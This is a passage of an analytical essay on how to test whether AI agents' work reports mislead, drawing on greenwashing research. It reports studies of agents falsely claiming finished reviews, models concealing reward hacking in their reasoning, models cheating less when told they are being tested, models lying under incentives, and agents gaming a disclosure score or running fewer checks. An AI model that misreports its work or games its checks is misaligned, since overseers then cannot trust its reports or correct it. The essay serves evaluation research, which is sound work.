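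An earlier test of code summaries appears to show a larger change. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But a model that does well on one kind of report can do badly on another. In Smyth and colleagues' study, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs.

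OpenAI's record is also mixed. Smyth and colleagues note that after its o3 model made false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models they tested came later but still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that a possible task is unfinished.

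OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In peralice's tests, which took only a couple of days, it cheated much less often than earlier models but seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether models disclose what influenced them

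An agent's log shows its actions but not always the reasons for them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and those reasons may appear there. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tests whether they do, using what amounts to a disclosure audit.

Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

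In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six kinds of task, it mentioned doing so in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Reasoning that contains no sign of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

Disclosure rates vary with the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, a difference that an average across both kinds would have hidden.

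These models are now old. Anthropic has scored newer ones for "unfaithful thinking", which means reasoning that would surprise someone in an important way if they had seen only the model's visible output. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Unlike in the hint test, the investigators didn't plant a known influence and check whether the model disclosed it.

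### Advice from an assistant with something to sell

A commission can influence advice the way a hint influences an answer. When Giannouris and colleagues gave models commercial goals, the models reordered and reworded the facts but left almost none out. The researchers had supplied those facts, whereas an assistant giving advice usually chooses which facts to look for.

An evaluator could test advice more directly by comparing an assistant's recommendations with and without a commission. Suppose the assistant recommends a fund to 30 of 100 customers without a commission and to 50 with one, and mentions the commission to 10 of those 50. The overall disclosure rate is 20%. But if the commission caused only the 20 extra recommendations, the disclosure rate among those could be from 0% to 50%.

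The evaluator could narrow this down by running the same 100 conversations under both conditions. They could then identify the customers whose recommendation changed, check whether the assistant had told them about the commission, and repeat each conversation to estimate how many recommendations would have changed by chance. A separate check should cover the fund's fees and risks, because an assistant can disclose its commission and still leave those out.

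### What makes AI easier to audit than a company

An evaluator can give an agent the same task many times and estimate how often its reports omit a fact. For example, if the migration agent omits the disabled tests from 14 of 20 reports, the estimated omission rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. A company publishes only one annual report for each year, so an evaluator can't use this method to estimate how often it would omit the same accident.

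The evaluator can also question a copy of the agent. Xu and colleagues copied sessions at fixed points and asked each copy about its work, so the questions couldn't affect the original. An auditor can't do this with a company's managers, who may change what they write next after being questioned. If a copy of the migration agent correctly answers "Did you disable any tests?", the agent could have put that fact in its report.

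Because Smyth and colleagues planted the problems, they also had the advantage of knowing which defects the files contained, whereas an environmental auditor rarely knows about every leak at a factory. But the researchers had to build and validate each task, so their first version has only five.

### What makes it harder

Logs can be too long to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions averaged about 61 tool calls, and each call can return pages of text. When Xu and colleagues gave a model everything that had appeared in the terminal, it still answered only 73.6% of the questions correctly, 19 points below its score with the full record. A simple search can reduce the reading. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, a search for irreversible commands, such as forced deletions, narrowed 355,942 actions to 1,148.

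The evaluator needs the complete log to confirm that the migration agent never tested the rollback. If an hour of the log is missing, the correct verdict is "unresolved".

The log may also contain no explanation for an omission. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate record of the agent's thinking, and those entries had a median length of 40 characters. An evaluator can show that the agent saw two tests fail and didn't report them, but usually can't tell whether it was hiding the failures or summarising badly. The audit can still measure the omission without knowing the motive, because the manager is equally uninformed in both cases.

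Testing can change the behaviour being tested, as it did with Volkswagen's cars. When peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Audits should therefore include a random sample of ordinary work as well as purpose-built tests.

Outsiders often depend on developers to find out how serious this problem is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of its investigations of Mythos 5.2. The company said little about whether this made the model look better or worse. It could compare the model's behaviour with and without that awareness, using access to the model's internal workings that customers don't have. Customers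 can still keep logs of what their own agents do and check the agents' reports against those logs.

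## Testing whether a score detects misleading communication

A score with a precise formula and good data can still fail to identify misleading reports. Testing it requires verified cases, which are communications that a court, regulator or controlled test has shown to be misleading. Greenwashing researchers have had very few such cases, and most have not used any.

### The shortage of verified cases

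Bernini and colleagues reviewed 127 empirical papers on greenwashing and found that 122 studied presumed cases. Only five studied cases that courts or official bodies had confirmed. Four of those five used qualitative methods such as case studies, which can't show how often a score is right. Bernini and colleagues worry that untested models could lead to a "witch-hunt" against companies that have done nothing wrong.

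Lublóy and colleagues searched more widely and included working papers, but still found that only nine of 111 studies examined actual incidents. Not all of these incidents are suitable for validating a score, because some incident-based measures use environmental violations or controversies, which can show that a company polluted or attracted criticism without showing that its reports misled anyone.

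Researchers who build text-analysis software have the same problem, as Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing. Such a dataset is hard to build because the evidence for a single case may be spread over several documents, judging it takes expertise, and publishing a list of offenders risks a defamation claim. Calamai and colleagues suggest using existing judgements, such as rulings by advertising regulators.

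*EmeraldMind* (2025) names one relevant public dataset, GreenClaims, and adds 620 examples. It took 37 combinations of company and year from GreenClaims, collected news articles, and used a language model to write both truthful and greenwashing claims. Developers can use these examples to try out detectors. But a detector that does well may only have learned to distinguish two kinds of model-written claim, and it may do worse on claims from real companies, whose lawyers check the wording.

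When researchers lack verified cases, they often use performance ratings instead. *Evaluating Multimodal AI for Greenwashing Detection* (2025) had ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 20 Polish sustainability reports for greenwashing, then compared the scores with a national ranking of the companies' performance. The researchers expected weaker performers to get worse greenwashing scores, but strong performers often got the worse scores.

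That result alone doesn't prove the chatbots wrong, since a company can perform well and still exaggerate. Stronger evidence against them is that they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0), so at most one of them could have been scoring the reports well.

### Why official records make a biased answer key

More court rulings would help, but regulators don't catch every kind of company equally often. Companies that invest heavily in lobbying and political connections face less scrutiny of their environmental claims, according to *Greenwashing firms are scrutinised less if they are in politicians' pockets*, an August 2026 press release from Durham University Business School. The argument is based on earlier literature and illustrative cases, not a statistical test, so it gives a plausible reason for bias in the records but no estimate of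 its size.

Even a moderate bias in regulators' records could make a validator choose the wrong detector. Suppose 100 companies mislead the public, 50 of them politically connected, and regulators catch 40 of the unconnected companies but only 10 of the connected ones. A perfect detector flags all 100, but it appears to be wrong about half of them when checked against the regulators' records, and its F1 score is 67%. A detector that flags only the 50 unconnected companies scores 80%, because the regulators also missed most of the connected ones.

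Complaints about AI systems are likely to have a similar bias. A manager will complain if an agent says the software works and it crashes an hour later, but can't complain about disabled tests they never learn of. Complaints and rulings are therefore a good source of examples of misleading communication, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that everything else is honest.

### What happens when misleading reports are rare

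Calamai and colleagues describe F1 dropping from 90% to 47% when climate paragraphs are rare, and the same can happen to a detector of misleading outputs. The table shows how performance changes as misleading outputs become rarer, for a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of other outputs. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are correct.

| Misleading outputs per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 |
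|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 370 | 333 | 63 | 84% | 87% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 15% |

The second row uses the rate at which Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports. The same detector could be useful for those reports and nearly useless for a kind of output that rarely misleads.

Reducing false alarms raises precision, the share of flagged outputs that are misleading, much more than catching the last few misleading outputs does. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are misleading, a score with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 32%. Raising the detection rate to 100% increases precision only to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% increases it to 83%.

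With 50 misleading outputs, an evaluator who just counted the 140 flags would conclude that 14% of the outputs were misleading, when the true share is 5%. If the error rates are known, the count can be corrected:

True share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. The correction recovers the overall rate but can't identify which 45 of the 140 flagged outputs were flagged correctly, so someone still has to check them by hand before accusing anybody.

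### Simple rules a score has to beat

A detector that flagged nothing would classify 950 of the 1,000 outputs correctly (95%), while the detector above classifies only 900 correctly. On a test set where half the outputs are misleading, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%, so a published F1 of 70% on such a set would be barely better than flagging everything.

Calamai and colleagues found that only 9% of the papers they studied compared their results with random guessing or with always choosing the most common answer. Fewer than half included a keyword search, and only three reported how well people did. Such comparisons can also show that a low score is better than it looks. On two tasks with many possible topics, models scored only 50% to 60%, but random guessing scored 5% to 7%.

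For agents' reports, an evaluator could try simple rules, such as flagging the shortest reports or those that never use words like "failed", "skipped" or "disabled". If such a rule works as well as the selective disclosure magnitude, the evaluator doesn't need to list and weight facts.

### Making verified cases for AI

AI evaluators can create the verified cases that greenwashing researchers lack. The plan below is a proposal, but other researchers have tried most of its parts.

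The evaluator first sets up tasks with known problems. For the migration, the evaluator could plant the defect that duplicates customer records, then confirm that it appears in the log. Some migrations should have no serious problem, so that a detector can't succeed by flagging everything.

The evaluator then writes an honest and a misleading report for each log, with similar length and tone. Writing these pairs is harder than deleting a sentence. Fox and colleagues tried to remove single facts completely from medical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers discarded the failures instead of fixing them. Someone who hasn't seen the edits should check the migration reports in the same way.

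The most revealing test keeps the report the same and changes the log. Suppose the software in a second migration had only 38 tests, all of them ran, no records were duplicated and the rollback worked. Report A would then be honest and leave out little that would worry a manager. Its tone, readability and share of vague statements would not change, so any score that uses only the text must give the honest and misleading cases the same result, however sophisticated the model behind it. A score that uses the log might tell them apart.

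To compare measures, the evaluator can calculate the share of pairs in which each one gives the misleading report the worse score, counting ties as half. Random guessing would average 50%. With only 100 pairs, a measure that gets 60 right has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%, so it might be no better than chance.

A score must do more than pick out the misleading report in a pair, because a manager gets only one report, with no honest version to compare it with. The evaluator should therefore set a threshold using some of the tasks, then apply it to single reports from other tasks and measure how often it catches misleading reports and how often it wrongly flags honest ones.

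### Measures that disagree

Comparing several measures on the same outputs can expose problems that a single measure would miss. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 professional reports on five disasters with 261 that language models wrote from social media posts. A judge scored each report on whether it covered each of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, funding and access to the affected area.

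On Cyclone Idai, reports from the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 for completeness and the professionals' reports scored 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But across the three disasters with the most data, the models' reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. The two kinds of report would have received equal ratings on a disclosure index, because a report can mention casualties without giving the official count.

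Kumar also tested three general-purpose measures against the completeness score. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a human-written report, showed no relationship with completeness. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, tended to be lower for more complete reports. Ratings from an LLM judge of general qualities such as clarity and credibility rose with completeness for some disasters and fell for others, so an evaluator who had tested the judge on one disaster could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the next.

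A good measure should also distinguish between outputs that differ only in candour. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests systems that can see only some of the relevant documents. In its due diligence scenario, two simple baseline systems both scored 0.583 for their answers. One left out what it couldn't see and presented its answer as complete every time, while the other always gave a warning. A measure of answer quality alone would not have distinguished between them.

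### Whether LLM judges notice what is missing

Many of these plans rely on an LLM judge to find omissions, so the judge needs testing too. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%. It scored 95% on numbers but only 31% on software changes, where no model exceeded 40%. The three models tested on inserted rather than removed lines found nearly all the additions to poems and scored at least 86% on software. Removed lines are probably harder to detect because language models work by attending to pieces of text, and a gap contains none. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably, which supports this explanation,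 but an evaluator can't add placeholders without knowing where the gaps are.

These models are now old, and an ordinary file-comparison program would do the task perfectly, so an evaluator checking whether an agent copied every line of a file should use one. A judge is needed when a report rewords the facts, a harder case that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, in which one note was sound and the other had a single error, either an omission or an added or altered fact. Eight versions of a GPT judge compared each note with the transcript of the consultation. Counting ties as half, the judges gave the flawed note the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. A Gemini judge scored 95% to 96% on additions and alterations but only 55% and 68% on omissions. The judge that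 Fox and colleagues use in production scored 52% on omissions.

Asking the judges to look for missing information made them flag more notes, including more sound ones. Splitting the task into steps worked better. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grades their importance, and checks whether each one appears in the note. It flags the note if any critical fact is missing. In another, a single prompt tells the model to follow similar steps and lets it reason through them.

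| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | – |
| Separate list, then a check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

If 5% of notes had omissions, precision would be 32% for the separate checks and about 24% for the single prompt. The separate checks catch far fewer cases than the hypothetical detector in the base-rate example, but their precision is the same because, at a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. The separate checks also identify the missing fact, so a person can verify the flag quickly, whereas the single prompt gives only a score.

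Fox and colleagues' results favour checking individual facts over averaging them. Sound notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes a note's average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. For the migration, an evaluator should check whether the report mentions the disabled tests instead of relying on a coverage score.

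The researchers had set both methods' rules after seeing some results, and neither rule worked as well on 261 notes from commercial AI products. The separate checks flagged more of the notes with omissions (52%), as did the single prompt (85%). But false alarms also rose, to 22% and 44% respectively, because real notes leave out many things that the test notes included. An evaluator who uses a published threshold without recalibrating it could flag nearly half of the acceptable reports.

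The separate checks were also worse than the simple judges at spotting false statements, because an invented fact doesn't reduce coverage. An evaluator who uses them therefore needs to test accuracy as well. The single prompt didn't have this weakness. But both methods almost always missed an omission if the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example if the examination section left out a finding that the diagnosis mentioned.

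*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that omissions are hard for any reviewer to find, not just language models. A reviewer can question each item on a list, but confirming that nothing is missing requires working out the whole list again. Reviewers can suggest missing items, but one large model suggested an average of 5.46 wrong ones each time. The gap between catching omissions and catching errors may be smaller for people than for LLM judges. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of both. That was a different task, so it doesn't show that doctors would do better than LLM judges on medical notes.

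Judges can also mistake an incomplete record for a complete one. In *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), models answered correctly in 76% to 100% of cases when the record was complete, but in at most 32% when it was partial and the right answer was that the matter was unknown. An evaluator should establish whether the record is complete before asking a judge about it.

A judge can apply its instructions correctly and still miss the harm. In IatroBench, the main judge found no omission harm in 477 of 551 medical answers (87%) where a more structured evaluation had found some. Two doctors who used the judge's scoring guide agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, or better. Gringras attributes the missed harm to the guide, which set a low harm score for any refusal that pointed the user to help they could use. Agreement with human raters therefore validates a judge only if the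 raters were free to look for harms the guide doesn't cover.

### Testing what readers believe afterwards

A misleading report leaves readers with false beliefs, so a score should ultimately be tested on whether it predicts those beliefs. Greenwashing researchers who survey people usually measure something else. Of the 52 studies in Bernini and colleagues' review that quantified greenwashing, 38 measured perceptions, most often by asking consumers whether they thought a company was greenwashing. Such a survey could miss a successful deception, because people who have been misled may not suspect it. The sellers in Rogers and colleagues' land sale, for example, didn't suspect the buyers who had misled them.

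For the migration, an evaluator could randomly give each manager Report A or an honest report of similar length, then ask whether any tests had failed and whether they would deploy the software. If 80% of Report A's readers wrongly believed that no tests had failed, compared with 15% of the honest report's readers, the misleading effect would be 65 percentage points. The evaluator could repeat this with other reports and see which score best predicts the size of the effect.

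The honest report is essential for comparison because people misread accurate information too. In *Objective vs. Perceived Corporate Greenness*, Fabisik and Rink (2026) asked 3,437 people to rate three companies each from "not green at all" to "very green", based on emissions figures that were not misleading. Participants could roughly tell high emitters from low ones, but they rated the highest emitters too green and the lowest not green enough. Without a comparison group, a researcher could have blamed greenwashing for the overly green ratings of the highest emitters.

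Finance professionals and sustainability experts did no better than other people, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that expert managers will notice when a report is misleading. The way emissions were presented mattered more than expertise. People judged companies more accurately when they saw emissions relative to revenue, or as the equivalent of a number of households, than when they saw only total tons. Adding the industry's median helped further. Showing the previous year's emissions made no difference, and using real company names made people's judgements worse.

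The honest migration report should therefore say "I disabled two of the 40 tests after they failed" and explain what those tests covered. Reporting only "38/40" would be accurate, but some managers might misunderstand it, and the test would then underestimate how much Report A misleads.

Reader tests are slow and expensive, and a manager who has read one version can't give a fresh reaction to another. They work best as an occasional check on cheaper scores. Using LLMs in place of readers would need separate validation, especially since the models in Yun and colleagues' study were more susceptible to spin than human experts.

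### What the tests can show about intent

Report A is misleading if it leaves managers with a false belief, whether or not the agent meant to deceive them. Bernini and colleagues similarly distinguish intentional greenwashing from unintentional greenwashing, which can start in a supply chain without management's knowledge. The distinction matters most to a developer, who would fix a careless summariser differently from a model that hides failures.

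The developer can begin by checking the agent's log to see whether the agent had the fact. Most of the official figures missing from the disaster reports in Kumar's study were also missing from the social media posts, so the models could not have included them. Even when a fact was available, the log doesn't show whether the agent could recall it and understand its importance.

Asking for the fact in another way can help. In one of Gringras's scenarios, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked for a schedule for reducing the dose, Claude Opus refused all five times, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a new prescription. When a psychiatrist described the same situation, it provided a schedule all five times.

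The model could evidently produce the information it had withheld from the patient. Llama 4, by contrast, did badly for both patients and doctors across the test, so its omissions could reflect ignorance. But the patient's and doctor's versions differed in wording and detail as well as in who was asking. Caution towards a patient also isn't deception, and Claude Opus had told the patient that it wouldn't give a schedule, whereas Report A gives the manager no such notice.

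The MASK benchmark, released in 2025, tests more directly for lying. It first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not the belief is correct. This separates dishonesty from error, which an ordinary accuracy test can't do. In the original tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

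Report A would pass a test of this kind, because the agent believes every sentence in it. To adapt the method to omissions, an evaluator could ask a copy of the agent whether it disabled any tests and whether a manager would want to know. If the copy answers yes to both, the agent had the information and could recognise its importance. The evaluator could then vary the incentive, as Giannouris and colleagues did for summaries. Suppose the agent mentions the disabled tests in 14 of 20 reports under neutral instructions, but in only 6 of 20 when its prompt says the operator wants the software approved. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.

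Together, these results would show that the agent knew the fact, could tell that it mattered and left it out more often when it had a reason to. Outside tests can get about that close to showing intent. The agent might still have learned in training that reports for eager clients are upbeat, without anything like a wish to deceive this manager. An evaluator can therefore report what was tested without saying that the agent lied.

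### How training on a score can spoil it

A score that detects misleading reports today may stop working once developers train models to score well on it. Companies already avoid words they expect software to count as negative. Training can make a model adapt to the score much more than companies do, because it rewards whatever raises the score over thousands of attempts.

The migration measures show what an agent might learn. The lowest possible selective disclosure magnitude for these ten facts is −0.40, which is Report C's score. An agent rewarded for the lowest score would report only the three serious problems, because adding any good news would raise its score. If the developer penalised only positive scores, the agent could avoid the penalty by saying nothing, so Report B would rank above Report A.

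Using the log doesn't remove the problem. If the developer penalises agents for leaving out failed tests, an agent can avoid the penalty by disclosing the failures, as intended, or by running fewer tests. Running fewer tests makes the report look more honest but the software less safe. This is one reason to include items about whether the agent ran each important check.

Gringras argues that medical AI has already had this kind of training. If developers punish harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, a model does best by withholding advice, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. The explanation fits the alprazolam answers, but Gringras didn't train any models to test it. The results didn't support a related prediction, that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to patients and to doctors, but the test was weak because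 it included only five models.

Tuning the detector can cause a milder version of the problem. Fox and colleagues used software that repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt and keeps the versions that score better. On the 20 consultations used to choose between prompts, the chosen prompt for one judge improved its comparisons of notes with omissions by 5.2 percentage points, though the gain was not statistically significant. On 47 consultations that the software had never used, the chosen prompt did 2.3 points worse than the original.

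They split the data by consultation instead of by note. This matters because notes on the same consultation share a transcript. An evaluator of agents' reports should likewise hold out whole tasks. If Report A were in the training set and Report C in the final test, the model could learn about the duplicate records from A and appear to detect them in C.

A held-back test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Fox and colleagues kept theirs away from the prompt-rewriting software, but they acknowledge that they later ran several other analyses on it without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Each time a developer changes the model after seeing the results, some information about the test leaks into the next version. An outside evaluator can help by holding the tasks, releasing only overall results and regularly replacing some of the tasks.

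Testing an agent on new tasks isn't enough if the score stays the same, because an agent that has learned to satisfy a checklist will satisfy it on unfamiliar migrations too. The evaluator should also keep at least one different kind of measure out of training, preferably the reader test. If the agent's score keeps improving but managers get no better at saying which tests failed, the developer should stop rewarding the score.
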